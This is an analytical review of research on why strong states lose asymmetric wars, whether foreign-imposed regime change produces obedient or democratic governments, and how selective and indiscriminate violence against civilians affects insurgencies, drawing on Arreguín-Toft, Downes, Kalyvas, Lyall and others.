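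Mack's supporters could answer the last point by noting that his argument requires a public or a rival elite able to stop a war, and that voters had much more influence over foreign policy in 1970 than in 1850. But democracy doesn't seem to be a handicap overall. Zhukov, who studied almost 200 insurgencies since 1804, found support for the view that democracies are more likely to defeat insurgents. Marcum found that democratic occupiers succeeded more often than others.

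### Direct and indirect strategies

Arreguín-Toft himself explains these outcomes by how the two sides fight. A direct approach attacks the enemy's armed forces to destroy its ability to fight, while an indirect approach tries to destroy its will to fight. The weaker side's indirect approach is guerrilla war, which avoids pitched battles and depends on a sympathetic population and a safe place to retreat to. The stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, such as killing civilians or holding them in concentration camps.

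He expects the stronger side to win when both sides use the same approach, because nothing offsets its advantage. If two regular armies meet in open battle, the larger one should win quickly. Guerrillas should also lose to an enemy willing to destroy the people or terrain that protect them. In the Murid War of 1830–59, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus repeatedly ambushed Russian columns in the forests of Chechnya. Russia eventually cut down the forests, moved its heavy artillery up to the mountain strongholds and destroyed them.

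Arreguín-Toft expects the weaker side to win when the approaches differ. A regular army can't easily force guerrillas into battle, and the civilians it kills while trying stir up more resistance. Bombing a country's cities while its forces are still defending it also tends to harden resistance, as Germany's bombing of London did. Both kinds of war take a long time. People who expected an easy victory lose patience, and the stronger side becomes politically vulnerable in the way Mack described. Arreguín-Toft therefore keeps part of Mack's argument but applies it only to wars that last longer than expected.

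The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which the two sides' approaches matched, and the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which they differed. The wars with differing approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for the others.

He attributes the trend to what armies and rebels learned from the wars of the 1940s. The United States, the Soviet Union and their European allies prepared to fight each other with tanks and aircraft. Rebels in places such as Algeria and Indochina copied the long guerrilla campaign that had brought Mao Zedong to power in China. Mismatched wars rose from 6 percent of asymmetric wars in 1800–49 to 22 percent in 1950–98.

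That increase is too small to explain most of the trend. If the weaker side's chances in each kind of war had stayed at their long-run averages, the increase would have raised the stronger side's failure rate by only about six percentage points, but the rate rose by about forty. The next table divides the wars in the appendix by strategy, leaving out 27 with missing strategy data.

| War began | Failures when approaches matched | Failures when approaches differed |
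|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 2 of 30 | 2 of 2 |
| 1850–99 | 11 of 62 | 3 of 7 |
| 1900–49 | 10 of 25 | 2 of 5 |
| 1950–98 | 12 of 30 | 7 of 8 |

Strong states became much more likely to fail even in the wars the theory expects them to win. Most of that change came before 1950, so Mao's example can't explain it. The theory fits the period after 1950 better. The failure rate in matched wars stayed at 40 percent, so the further rise in failures came from mismatched wars and those with missing strategies. But there were only 22 mismatched wars in two centuries, and the 63 percent figure depends on 14 of them.

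Several of the best-known defeats of strong states also contradict Arreguín-Toft's theory. He lists the French war in Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as matched, which means the stronger side should have won, but it lost both. In Algeria, French forces used torture to defeat the insurgents in the Battle of Algiers in 1957, but when this became public, opposition to the war grew in France and resistance grew in Algeria. Arreguín-Toft concludes that barbarism can win a war but lose the peace, yet in his statistics he counts Algeria simply as a defeat.

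### Vietnam and the problem of labeling a war

The Vietnam War contained all four combinations of strategies. From March 1965 to late 1968, the United States bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the war in the South. The North defended itself directly, with fighter aircraft and missiles, and did not change its aims. In battles between regular units, the United States usually won through its firepower, so the North put more of its effort into guerrilla war.

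In Vietnam, the Americans first sent regular troops to find and destroy guerrilla units, but their heavy use of artillery and air strikes alienated the people whose support they needed. They later turned to the Phoenix program, which targeted the guerrillas' leaders. Arreguín-Toft classifies the program as mild barbarism, and judges that it worked and that US forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969. The war went on for four more years, and by then the American public wanted to get out.

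A gentler method also worked in some places. Small units of US Marines lived alongside village militias, secured one village at a time and patrolled outward. This method was lawful but slow, and Arreguín-Toft thinks time favored the guerrillas. He recommends that governments prepare their citizens for long wars and train forces specifically for such wars.

He writes in his article that he classified the American war in Vietnam as mismatched, but his appendix lists it as matched. Correcting one entry would not change the overall pattern. A larger problem is that when strategies changed during a war, as they did in 29 cases, he classified the war by the strategies in use at the end. Britain's second war against the Boers (1899–1902) counts as matched because it ended with Boer guerrillas facing British concentration camps. A strong state that keeps fighting until it finds a method that works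 can therefore end up in the matched group, while one that gives up earlier stays in the mismatched group. Part of the difference in win rates may therefore reflect persistence more than strategy.

### Armies that lost contact with civilians

In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Lyall and Wilson attribute the increasing defeats of stronger sides mostly to vehicles. Soldiers in the nineteenth century moved on foot and got many of their supplies locally, so they had to deal with the people around them and learned a lot about them. After the First World War, armies increasingly traveled in vehicles and brought their own fuel and food. Lyall and Wilson argue that such armies collect less information, so they have more trouble telling insurgents from everyone else and therefore reward and punish the wrong people.

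Lyall and Wilson tested this on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, measuring mechanization by the number of soldiers per vehicle. States with more mechanized armies were more likely to lose, as were states occupying foreign territory and states whose opponents had outside support. They also compared two US Army divisions in Iraq in 2003–04, the heavily mechanized 4th Infantry Division and the 101st Airborne Division, which had far fewer vehicles. The 101st had more success against the insurgency.

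The mechanism is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is hard to interpret because so much else changed as armies mechanized. Nationalism spread, empires lost legitimacy and insurgents got better weapons. A model can account for some of these changes, but others are hard to measure. The Iraq comparison avoids this problem because both divisions served in the same period, but they worked in different places. The 4th Infantry was responsible for the area around Tikrit, near Saddam Hussein's birthplace.

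Mechanization also doesn't explain some defeats. Portugal fought its African wars largely with light infantry and still lost its colonies, and Britain lost most of Ireland in 1921, when armies had only begun to mechanize.

### Why colonial armies used to win

MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argues that colonial armies won so often because political conditions favored them. He rejects explanations based on how armies are organized or on how deadly and determined insurgents have become.

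Changes in political conditions could explain why strong states began to fail even when both sides used the same kind of strategy. A nineteenth-century empire could recruit soldiers and allies from groups that disliked the rebels. Other great powers seldom armed its opponents, and people at home rarely heard much about how its army behaved. By the 1960s, the Soviet Union and China were supplying anticolonial movements, newly independent neighbors were sheltering them, and most members of the United Nations opposed colonial rule. Such changes would make any war against a local population harder, whatever strategy the stronger side chose.

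The wars themselves also changed. MacDonald's later article *Civilized Barbarism* lists 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003, and wars of this kind make up well over half of Arreguín-Toft's cases from 1850–99. Most of those were wars of conquest, often against small kingdoms or peoples with few modern weapons. By 1950, conquest had become rare and the remaining colonial wars were mostly attempts to keep territory, so comparing the two periods means comparing different tasks.

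Arreguín-Toft's list includes nine wars from 1950 on in which Britain, France or Portugal fought rebels in African colonies or Cyprus, and the colonial power failed in eight of them. By a rough estimate, excluding those nine lowers the stronger side's failure rate for 1950–98 from 52 to 43 percent. That is still more than twice the rate for 1850–99, so the end of the European empires explains only part of the rise.

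MacDonald's explanation fits more of the evidence than the other three, partly because "political conditions" covers so much. It would be easier to test if scholars could show which condition mattered most, for instance by comparing rebellions that had a foreign sponsor with others in the same empire that didn't.

### Governments still usually beat guerrillas

Balcells and Kalyvas (2014) found in *Does Warfare Matter* that guerrilla war usually fails, despite the reputation it gained from successes in Cuba and Vietnam as the best weapon of the weak. They divided 147 civil wars fought between 1944 and 2004 into three types. In conventional civil wars, both sides have heavy weapons and fight along clear front lines, as in Libya in 2011. In irregular wars, lightly armed guerrillas face a regular army, as in Afghanistan after 2001. In the third type, both sides are poorly armed, as in Liberia.

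Governments won 66 percent of the irregular wars and rebels 11 percent, while 22 percent ended in a draw. Rebels did best in conventional wars. Irregular wars were by far the longest, averaging 113 months compared with 40 for conventional ones. Balcells and Kalyvas suggest that guerrilla tactics make it easier to start and sustain a rebellion, but not to win it.

This doesn't mean that a weak group would do better to fight in the open, because rebels who can field tanks and hold a front line are usually stronger to begin with. Huth, Lichbach and colleagues (2015) likewise argue that material strength helps explain which rebel groups win, and that earlier research put too much weight on the groups' political and economic programs. A group that can't match the government's army may have almost no chance of winning without guerrilla tactics, even if its chance with them is also poor.

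The 66 percent figure is also a poor guide to an occupier's chances. Most of the governments in these wars were fighting in their own countries and, unlike an occupier, had nowhere to withdraw to. Lyall and Wilson found that occupiers were more likely than other states to lose. In Marcum's data, an occupier facing an insurgency had only a 17 percent predicted chance of achieving its aims.

After the Cold War, irregular wars became less common and the other two types of civil war more common. Balcells and Kalyvas attribute this change to the end of American and Soviet aid, which had helped keep governments stronger than their opponents while giving weak rebels the means to fight a guerrilla war. Rebels could therefore have won a larger share of civil wars even if guerrillas had become no more effective. Balcells and Kalyvas also report that government victories had become more frequent again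 in the decade before they wrote.

### What counts as a win

Balcells and Kalyvas have a separate category for draws, which they define as settlements in which the government gives in to some of the rebels' demands. Arreguín-Toft counts a stalemate as a failure for the stronger side. Governments failed in a third of irregular wars if draws count as failures, and in a ninth if only rebel victories do. Both figures are correct, but quoting either without its definition can mislead, because counting draws as failures triples the guerrillas' apparent success rate.

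How strictly military success is defined also affects what best predicts it. Zhukov found that a state's type of government was the strongest predictor under some definitions but not others. In Arreguín-Toft's data, though, stalemates make only a modest difference to the trend. The Korean War, the 1965 Kashmir war and the 1969–70 fighting between Israel and Egypt all ended roughly where they began. Leaving them out lowers the failure rate for 1950–98 from 52 to 49 percent.

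Wars are harder to classify when the stronger side won the fighting but gave up the territory. Arreguín-Toft records Malaya and Kenya as British victories because Britain defeated the rebels, although both countries had become independent by 1963. He records Cyprus as a British failure, although the Greek Cypriot rebels did not get the union with Greece they wanted and Britain has kept two military bases on the island. All three wars would count as British failures if a scholar asked only whether Britain kept the colony, but they might count as successes if the scholar asked whether the rebels got what they fought for.

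Which side counts as the winner can also depend on when a researcher records the outcome. The publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, refers to an American victory in Afghanistan within a few months. The Taliban were back in power by 2021. The appendix records the Chechen war of 1994–96 and the first phase of Sri Lanka's war with Tamil rebels as failures for the government. But Russia invaded Chechnya again in 1999 and regained control, and Sri Lanka's army destroyed the main Tamil rebel force, the Tamil Tigers, in 2009.

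### Wars since the data end

Arreguín-Toft's dataset stops in 1998, Lyall and Wilson's in 2005, and the longer of Balcells and Kalyvas's two in 2008, so they cannot show whether strong states are still doing worse. Some later wars are useful for testing the explanations, however.

In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's government had regained most of the country by 2020 with Russian and Iranian help, and the war might well have appeared as a government victory in a list that ended then. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 after an offensive of less than two weeks, when his foreign supporters were busy with other wars. This fits the idea that political conditions matter more than tactics, because the government collapsed when its outside help weakened.

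Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a harder case for Arreguín-Toft. Russia had more than three times Ukraine's population and at least four times as many active troops, enough to meet his threshold. Both sides fought mainly with regular armies, so his theory would predict a quick Russian victory. Instead, Russian forces had to retreat from around Kyiv within about six weeks. His measure of power leaves out the weapons and intelligence Ukraine received from abroad, and how badly Russia planned the attack.

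## Whether imposed rulers survive, obey and democratize

Russia never got far enough to install a new government in Kyiv. When states do install one, the new ruler may soon fall, defy them, or govern as a dictator when they wanted a democracy. Regime change often succeeds in one of these respects and fails in another, so a single verdict on whether it works would be misleading. Augusto Pinochet, who took power in Chile's 1973 coup, lasted more than sixteen years as a dictator. Japan went through five prime ministers in less than seven years of occupation, yet it became a stable democracy and a lasting American ally.

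### How installed rulers lose power

About 65 percent of political leaders since 1875 left office by their country's normal procedures, such as elections. Fewer than 20 percent left through force or the threat of it, and most of the rest died in office or left in other ways. These figures come from Downes's 2011 essay on Artepolitica, which used data compiled by Hein Goemans, Giacomo Chiozza and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch.

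Rulers installed by a foreign power did far worse. Domestic opponents violently ousted 65 percent of them, usually within five years. That figure excludes rulers whom a foreign power had restored to office. A leader ousted this way is likely to face prison, exile or death, so an installed ruler has good reason to put his survival ahead of his patron's wishes.

The gap between 65 and 20 percent probably overstates the harm that foreign installation does, because foreign powers don't pick countries at random. Outside powers have overthrown eight leaders of Honduras, and a country so easy to interfere in may be prone to coups anyway. If opponents violently removed 40 percent of leaders in similar countries that had no intervention, foreign installation would account for 25 percentage points of the gap, not 45.

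In his book *Catastrophic Success*, Downes returned to the problem by matching installed rulers with similar leaders who had come to power in other ways. He still concluded that regime change makes violent removal more likely. His chapter *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and the Survival of Leaders* (2021) argues that this is especially true when the intervening state simply replaces one leader with another.

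The book's models treat peaceful and violent removal as competing risks. A prime minister who loses an election can no longer be removed in a coup, so a country with working elections will have fewer violent removals even if its leaders don't last long. Downes notes that leaders in West Germany, Japan and Panama served out their terms and left office normally. New institutions may therefore protect an intervening state's interests by giving people a way to replace a ruler without overturning the rest of the political system.

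All these figures cover only attempts that replaced a leader, and many attempts fail. A Cato Institute review of the research reports O'Rourke's finding that 39 percent of covert attempts during the Cold War replaced the leader, compared with 66 percent of overt ones.

An intervening state can keep what it gained even after the ruler it imposed falls. Chile, for example, kept its treaty with Peru after Iglesias lost power. The table gives five other cases, chosen to show how widely results vary.

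| Ruler | Foreign backer | In power | How he lost power | Relations with the backer afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos Castillo Armas, Guatemala | United States | 1954–57 | Assassination | Friendly |
| David Dacko, Central African Republic | France | 1979–81 | Coup | Friendly |
| Laurent Kabila, Congo | Rwanda and Uganda | 1997–2001 | Assassination | Already at war |
| Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, Iran | United States and Britain | 1953–79 | Revolution | Hostile with the United States |
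| Augusto Pinochet, Chile | United States | 1973–90 | Lost a referendum | Friendly |

The Shah of Iran had been on the throne since 1941, but the 1953 coup against Mossadegh gave him control of the government. He cooperated with the United States for a quarter of a century, but more than four decades of hostility between the two countries followed. In Guatemala, Castillo Armas lasted only three years, yet a later president let the CIA train Cuban exiles there. Iran would rate as the better result if we compared only how long each ruler survived.

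### Whether relations improve

The strongest evidence that regime change helps the intervening state comes from wars between states. In *Ensuring Peace*, Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) examined every period of peace that followed a ceasefire in an interstate war between 1914 and 2001, and found that peace lasted longer when the war had ended in an imposed regime change. The strength of the ceasefire agreement made almost no difference. An essay in E-International Relations adds that imposing a new regime kept the peace more reliably than sending peacekeepers.

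The effect faded over time if the victor had installed a puppet, but not if it had installed a democracy. This may be because a puppet regime's friendliness depends on one ruler, who may not last. But the best-known imposed democracies, West Germany and Japan, also hosted American troops and shared an enemy with the United States in the Soviet Union, so democracy may not be the only reason the effect lasted there.

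Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, argue that regime change seldom improves relations between the two states involved. Downes develops the argument in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and Interstate Relations* (2021), a chapter of his book. He examines whether the two states had a militarized dispute (one in which a state threatens, displays or uses force) in the decade after the regime change, and compares their UN General Assembly votes and alliances. He concludes that regime change does not reduce the chance of conflict between them.

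Their explanation is the competing principals problem, which can turn a ruler against his patron. Afghanistan's Hamid Karzai, who came to power with American help, eventually sent the US government "my anger, my extreme anger". Rwanda and Uganda put Kabila in power in 1997, but in 1998 he ordered Rwandan troops out of Congo, and both countries were soon fighting to remove him.

The finding has been controversial. Ruolin Su and Michael Poznansky each published a response, and Downes and O'Rourke replied to both, in Su, Downes and O'Rourke's *Correspondence* (2017) and Poznansky, Downes and O'Rourke's *Correspondence* (2017).

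The 2008 and 2016 results could both be correct, despite appearing contradictory, because they rest on different comparisons. Lo and colleagues studied only countries that had just fought a war. They compared defeated states where the victor had replaced the government to defeated states where the government had survived, often with the original quarrel unsettled. Downes and O'Rourke included covert coups and other cases in which one country changed the regime of another it had never fought.

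Suppose that two states that have recently fought each other have a 40 percent chance of clashing again within ten years, and that replacing the loser's government lowers this to 10 percent. Suppose also that similar states with no recent war have a 10 percent chance of clashing whether or not one overthrows the other's government. With these invented figures, a study of postwar peace would find that regime change cuts the risk by three quarters, while a study mostly of countries that had not been at war would find little or no effect.

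Some regime changes also had little room to improve relations. The United States was already the main ally of President Ngo Dinh Diem's government in South Vietnam when it backed the coup against him in 1963. But governments often target the countries that worry them most. A reply to Downes in Boston Review argued that the size of the perceived threat explains when the United States has recently chosen to use force. If a study doesn't fully account for how bad relations were beforehand, its results may make the new ruler look responsible for hostility he inherited.

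World War II may also strongly influence the 2008 result. Data on peace after wars usually treat each pair of former enemies separately, so the Allied victory can count many times. A victor can also usually replace a government only after winning decisively. Lo and colleagues tested whether postwar shifts in the balance of power affected how long peace lasted, but Germany and Japan were defeated so completely that the effect of their new governments is hard to separate from the effect of their defeat.

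Replacing the government of a beaten enemy probably makes another war with that enemy less likely, while overthrowing a government that posed no military threat probably brings little improvement. Neither result shows that the new government will obey. Iraq has not attacked the United States since 2003, but in January 2020 its parliament passed a resolution calling for foreign troops to leave.

Trade offers some evidence that imposed rulers obey. According to the Cato Institute's review, countries where the CIA had covertly changed the regime during the Cold War imported more American goods, and the increase came in industries where American firms were not especially competitive. This suggests that the new governments were favoring American sellers. More often, regime change left trade flat or reduced it, because the resulting instability scared companies away. The insurgency that followed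 the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1916 forced foreign sugar companies to cut back, and some stopped operating there. After the intervention in Haiti in 1994, no American firm invested in the country for eight years.

### Whether democracy follows

Counts of how often the United States has created democracies by force vary. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) counted 18 occasions on which the United States had used its military to impose democratic rule. Democracy lasted in five cases, or 28 percent: Germany, Japan, Italy, Panama and Grenada. The Cato Institute cites a count by Downes and Monten in which only three of 28 American regime changes, or 11 percent, produced a lasting democracy.

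The other 25 countries behind the lower figure include some where the United States never tried to build a democracy. In his 2011 essay, Downes wrote that Grenada in 1983 was the only Cold War case in which a democratic intervener tried to promote democracy. In places such as Guatemala and Chile, the United States wanted an anticommunist government and got one. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs argue that democracies generally prefer a compliant foreign ruler to an elected one, who has to please voters. Peceny points out that Downes and Monten's data count against a strong version of this argument, because several democracies tried to build democratic institutions in the countries where they intervened.

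In *Forced to Be Free*, Downes and Monten (2013) examined seventy regime changes imposed in the twentieth century. Sponsoring elections and similar reforms did little to bring about democracy unless the country was economically developed and fairly homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. Japan and West Germany were industrialized and homogeneous. In Iraq, by contrast, the fall of Saddam Hussein set off a conflict between Sunni and Shia Muslims that made it hard to agree on how to share power.

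The Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a policy brief by Downes and Monten, adds that such interventions on average brought little gain in democracy compared with similar countries that had no regime change. This was true whether or not the intervening state was a democracy. Replacing only the leader was least likely to help, since rulers who depend on foreign support rarely want to risk a free election. Restoring an earlier democracy worked much better, as in France, Belgium and the Netherlands after the German occupation. But those countries had been democracies until Germany invaded, so their recovery is weak evidence that outsiders can create a democracy where there wasn't one before.

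The evidence against institution-building is weaker than the brief makes it sound. Peceny notes that in Downes and Monten's full dataset of 6,618 observations, efforts to build democratic institutions had a strong positive relationship with democracy. When Downes and Monten matched each country with similar ones, the relationship weakened and was significant only at the 10 percent level. This means that if the efforts had no effect, chance alone would produce a relationship at least that strong up to one time in ten. Most researchers want 5 percent or less. Peceny agrees with Downes and Monten that the matched comparison deserves more weight, but that comparison leaves the effect uncertain rather than showing that it is zero.

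Peceny also thinks their definition excludes some successes. Several countries became consolidated democracies after UN peacekeeping missions, and American pressure helped make El Salvador and the Philippines more democratic. The definition also excludes failures, which would push the results the other way, so he doesn't claim to know what a broader study would find. Nomikos, Downes and Monten (2013) also debated the article's findings in *Correspondence*.

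James Dobbins and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, offer the main rival explanation, which is that the time, manpower and money an occupier commits matter more than conditions in the country. Germany and Japan can't be used to decide between the two explanations, because they had both favorable conditions and a great deal of American help. Iraq and Afghanistan are better tests, because conditions there were poor but the United States and its partners spent trillions of dollars over many years. Afghanistan's elected government collapsed in 2021, and Downes and Monten judged in their brief that Iraq was barely more democratic after a decade of war than before the invasion.

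Panama and Grenada became democracies after short interventions, which also suggests that local conditions matter more than the intervener's effort. In Panama, Guillermo Endara had won an election in May 1989 that Noriega annulled, and he took office during the American invasion that December. Both countries are small, however, so the American forces were large relative to the population. Effort may be necessary in a large country, but it was not sufficient in Iraq or Afghanistan.

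According to Downes and Monten, this creates a paradox, because the weak, poor states that are easiest to overthrow, and therefore the most tempting targets, are also the least likely to become democracies afterward.

Helping a favored party win an election is a gentler way to choose another country's government, but it has similar problems. Dov Levin found that foreign help makes the favored side more likely to win, but also makes the country less democratic over time and doesn't bring closer relations. In Guyana, Prime Minister Forbes Burnham's party won later elections with fraud methods it had learned from the CIA.

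### What a conqueror would need

Obedience is the only one of the three outcomes a conqueror needs. Chile needed Iglesias to obey only until he had signed the treaty, but a conqueror who wants taxes, labor or military help every year needs obedience from whoever is in office.

A ruler's survival is useful to the conqueror only if it serves the conqueror's aims. Replacing one cooperative ruler with another may do the conqueror little harm, but a ruler who stays in power and turns against his patron, as Kabila did, can be worse than no ruler at all. The conqueror doesn't necessarily need democracy either. It may help if his only aim is to avoid another war and the country can sustain it, but voters are unlikely to keep electing people who hand over their money to a foreign power.

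Obedience is also the outcome these studies measure least directly. A country can keep the peace and vote with its patron at the United Nations while ignoring most of what the patron asks. Marcum's data on whether occupiers secured their main goals are a more direct measure, but many of those occupiers still had troops in the country when they achieved those goals.

Once a conqueror withdraws its troops, it has to rely on the ruler's own reasons to cooperate. The ruler with the strongest reasons is often one who would fall without foreign support, and keeping him in power takes substantial resources. Downes observes that installed dictators who lasted, such as Pinochet and the Shah, usually relied on repression and continuing help from the state that had backed them.

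## Whether violence against civilians suppresses or feeds resistance

Repression can keep a ruler in power, but it can also drive people into revolt. Marcum found that occupiers who coerced civilians were less likely to succeed, while Weisiger thinks a quick and often brutal response to the first rebels can prevent a guerrilla war. Both compared whole wars or occupations, whose outcomes also depend on many other things. Other scholars have compared villages or districts within a single war, and much of their work is relevant to a theory by Kalyvas.

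In "A Theory of Irregular War I" and later chapters of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), Kalyvas distinguishes selective violence, which punishes people for what they individually did, from indiscriminate violence, which strikes them for where they live or what group they belong to. He argues that selective violence deters people from helping the enemy and that indiscriminate violence usually backfires. But selective violence requires information that only local people have.

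### Why people inform

Guerrillas hide among civilians, so an army may be unable to find an enemy it could easily beat. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. But guerrillas are vulnerable once someone identifies them. Between 1942 and 1944, the French Resistance lost more people through betrayal in its own ranks than through German efforts alone.

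Kalyvas thinks the best way to find out who is helping the guerrillas is denunciation, in which people volunteer information about their neighbors. Captured documents and aerial photographs rarely reveal who the helpers are, and torture often produces false confessions.

Kalyvas thinks people's behavior in wartime, including which side they inform for, is weak evidence of which side they prefer. He cites an account of a Vietnamese village where a farmer might attend a midnight rally held by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, and vote in a government election the next morning. The Viet Cong could report that 90 percent of the villagers actively supported the revolution, while the village chief could report that more than 95 percent had voted, almost all of them for anti-communists.

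People inform for many reasons, including ideology, money and private grudges. Since some of these motives exist almost everywhere, Kalyvas concentrates on the danger of informing. In a small community, a victim's family can often guess who informed, and can denounce that person to the other side in return.

Kalyvas models the decision to inform on a rival with three quantities. Let *x* be what an informer gains from the rival's death, *y* the loss from being killed in revenge, and *q* the probability of that revenge. A person informs only if *x* is greater than *qy*, which means *q* must be less than *x/y*. In his numerical example, *x* is 33 and *y* is 100, so people inform only when the probability of revenge is below 33 percent.

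That probability depends on who controls the area. If an army can keep the guerrillas out day and night, the victim's family has nobody to turn to and the informer is fairly safe. If the army leaves at dusk, the guerrillas could kill an informer, so even someone who hates them has reason to keep quiet. Kalyvas therefore expects control to produce collaboration, whatever people privately think of the two sides.

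This creates a vicious circle, because an army needs information to gain control of an area but has trouble getting it without already having control. An outside force can break the circle by moving in enough troops to hold the area. It still needs local agents to tell it whom to punish, though, and recruiting them sets part of the population against the rest. Kalyvas considers this a major reason wars of occupation turn into civil wars.

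### Where the theory predicts violence

Kalyvas divides a country at war into five zones by how much control the government or the insurgents have in each. For this purpose, an occupier counts as the government.

| Who controls the area | Selective violence | Indiscriminate violence |
|---|---|---|
| Government, fully | Little or none | By insurgents, if any |
| Government, mostly | By the government | By insurgents, but less likely |
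| Both sides equally | Little or none | Unlikely |
| Insurgents, mostly | By the insurgents | By the government, but less likely |
| Insurgents, fully | Little or none | By the government, if any |

Kalyvas expects selective violence to be most common where one side's control is strong but incomplete, because some people there help its enemy and others feel safe enough to inform on them. Where one side has full control, hardly anyone dares to help the enemy, so there are few people to punish.

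His most surprising prediction is that areas held equally by both sides should be fairly peaceful for civilians. Many people there help both sides, but nobody tells either side whom to kill because neither can protect its informers.

People often make false denunciations to settle private feuds, so selective violence can hit the wrong people. It can still deter others if they believe the killers choose their victims for a reason. Kalyvas quotes an Algerian who assumed that people killed by the FLN, the main independence movement, were traitors "since the FLN executed them".

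The theory assumes that people decide whether to inform based on who controls their village now, with little thought about who will control it later. Kalyvas defends this by pointing out that people in a war often live from day to day and expect it to end sooner than it does. The assumption is less convincing under an occupier that has announced when it will leave.

### How poor intelligence can produce recruits

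Indiscriminate violence weakens the incentive to obey. If a government's shells are as likely to hit people who avoided the insurgency as people who joined it, people gain no safety by staying out and may gain some protection by joining.

*The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* considers several possible reasons why governments use indiscriminate violence even though it backfires, including ignorance and institutional constraints, but emphasizes that it takes far fewer resources than selective violence. Kalyvas expects governments to become more selective as they learn that indiscriminate violence backfires, except in conflicts where one side is so much stronger that its opponents can't protect anyone.

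A hypothetical example shows why intelligence matters so much. Suppose government fire hits ten insurgents and ninety civilians. The insurgency grows if those ninety civilian casualties lead more than ten other people to join it. If better intelligence meant that fifty of the 100 people hit were insurgents, the insurgency would grow only if each civilian casualty led to more than one recruit on average. In general, if *p* is the share of those hit who are insurgents and *k* is the average number of recruits per civilian hit, the insurgency grows when *k* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

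If the government has no intelligence, *p* is the insurgents' share of the population. If they make up 2 percent of it, one recruit for every 49 civilians hit is enough to replace their losses. A government therefore needs better intelligence as the number of insurgents falls. But *k* also depends on whether the insurgents can arm, hide and feed the people who want to join. If they can't, even very inaccurate fire may reduce their numbers.

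Losing popular support can be costly in another way. Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress (2011), in *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts*, adapted a standard mathematical model of attrition in battle to revolts in which each side fights better among its own supporters. In their basic model, the initial sizes of the two forces don't affect who wins. The government wins outright only if

*r* < *S*/(1 − *S*),

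where *S* is the share of the population that supports the government, and *r* is the rebels' effectiveness in areas that favor them divided by the government's effectiveness there. With 60 percent support, the government can win even if the rebels are up to 1.5 times as effective as it is in those areas. With 40 percent, the government has to be more than 1.5 times as effective as the rebels on the rebels' own ground.

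The model doesn't include any effect of government violence on support. Loyalties stay fixed in one version and shift toward whichever side controls more of the population in a second. The model can therefore show how a loss of support would harm a government, but not whether bombing a village causes that loss.

### Shelling in Chechnya

The best-known evidence that indiscriminate violence can suppress resistance comes from Russia's second war in Chechnya. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people.

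Armies usually shell places where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to tell whether the shelling affects later attacks. Lyall argues that the strikes he studied were close to random. Most came from a base whose doctrine was to fire at irregular times, without evidence of enemy movement, to make travel risky for insurgents. The rest came from another base and happened mainly because soldiers were drunk or made mistakes.

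He matched each shelled village with one that had not been shelled, using factors such as population, altitude, recent Russian sweeps and recent insurgent attacks. He then compared the ninety days before each strike with the ninety days after it.

| | Average attacks before | Average attacks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Matched villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

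The shelled villages thus had about half an attack fewer than if they had followed the same trend as the others, a reduction of 24 percent. Lyall also found no sign that the insurgents had moved to neighboring villages within about five kilometers. Attacks did not seem to be building up slowly either, since insurgents who struck after a shelling were most likely to do so in the first two weeks.

He suggests that shelling shows villagers that the insurgents can't protect them, so they press the insurgents to stop. His own evidence casts some doubt on this. Villagers often petitioned the Russian authorities to stop firing and blamed drunken soldiers, so many evidently held the Russians responsible. Restraining the insurgents also wouldn't reliably protect villagers from random shelling. Attacks may instead have fallen because the insurgents lost fighters or supplies, or found it too dangerous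 to move around.

*Random or Retributive?*, which Siroky co-wrote using ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages, distinguishes random violence from violence that punishes a place for an earlier attack. It accepts that both kinds reduced insurgent activity in the targeted places in the short term, but argues that this doesn't prove they were effective. A man who wants revenge may wait a year or join a group in another district. Lyall's tests would miss both responses, and he warns against using his ninety-day results to predict how a war will end.

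### Bombing in Vietnam

Two studies of Vietnam reached the opposite conclusion. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) examined more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets between July and December 1969. It combined records of air strikes within two kilometers of each hamlet with the military's ratings of how far the Viet Cong controlled it. The military calculated these ratings from questionnaires that American officers living in the districts filled in regularly.

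The United States bombed hamlets under full Viet Cong control about ten times as often as those under full government control, and about four times as often as the most contested ones. This fits Kalyvas's prediction about where governments use indiscriminate violence. Because bombed hamlets were more likely to be under Viet Cong control already, the study compares hamlets that had the same control rating in July.

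Of the hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 percent of those bombed in September were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed. When the researchers matched hamlets on population, wealth, terrain and control of the surrounding district, they found that bombing raised the probability of continued full control by a smaller amount, about 13 percentage points.

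The hamlets could still have differed in ways the data didn't record. Kocher and colleagues tried to address this with an instrument, a variable that affects where bombs fall but has no other connection to the outcome. They chose Viet Cong control in July and August. This is a weak choice, because insurgent strength in August could affect insurgent strength in December in many ways besides attracting bombs.

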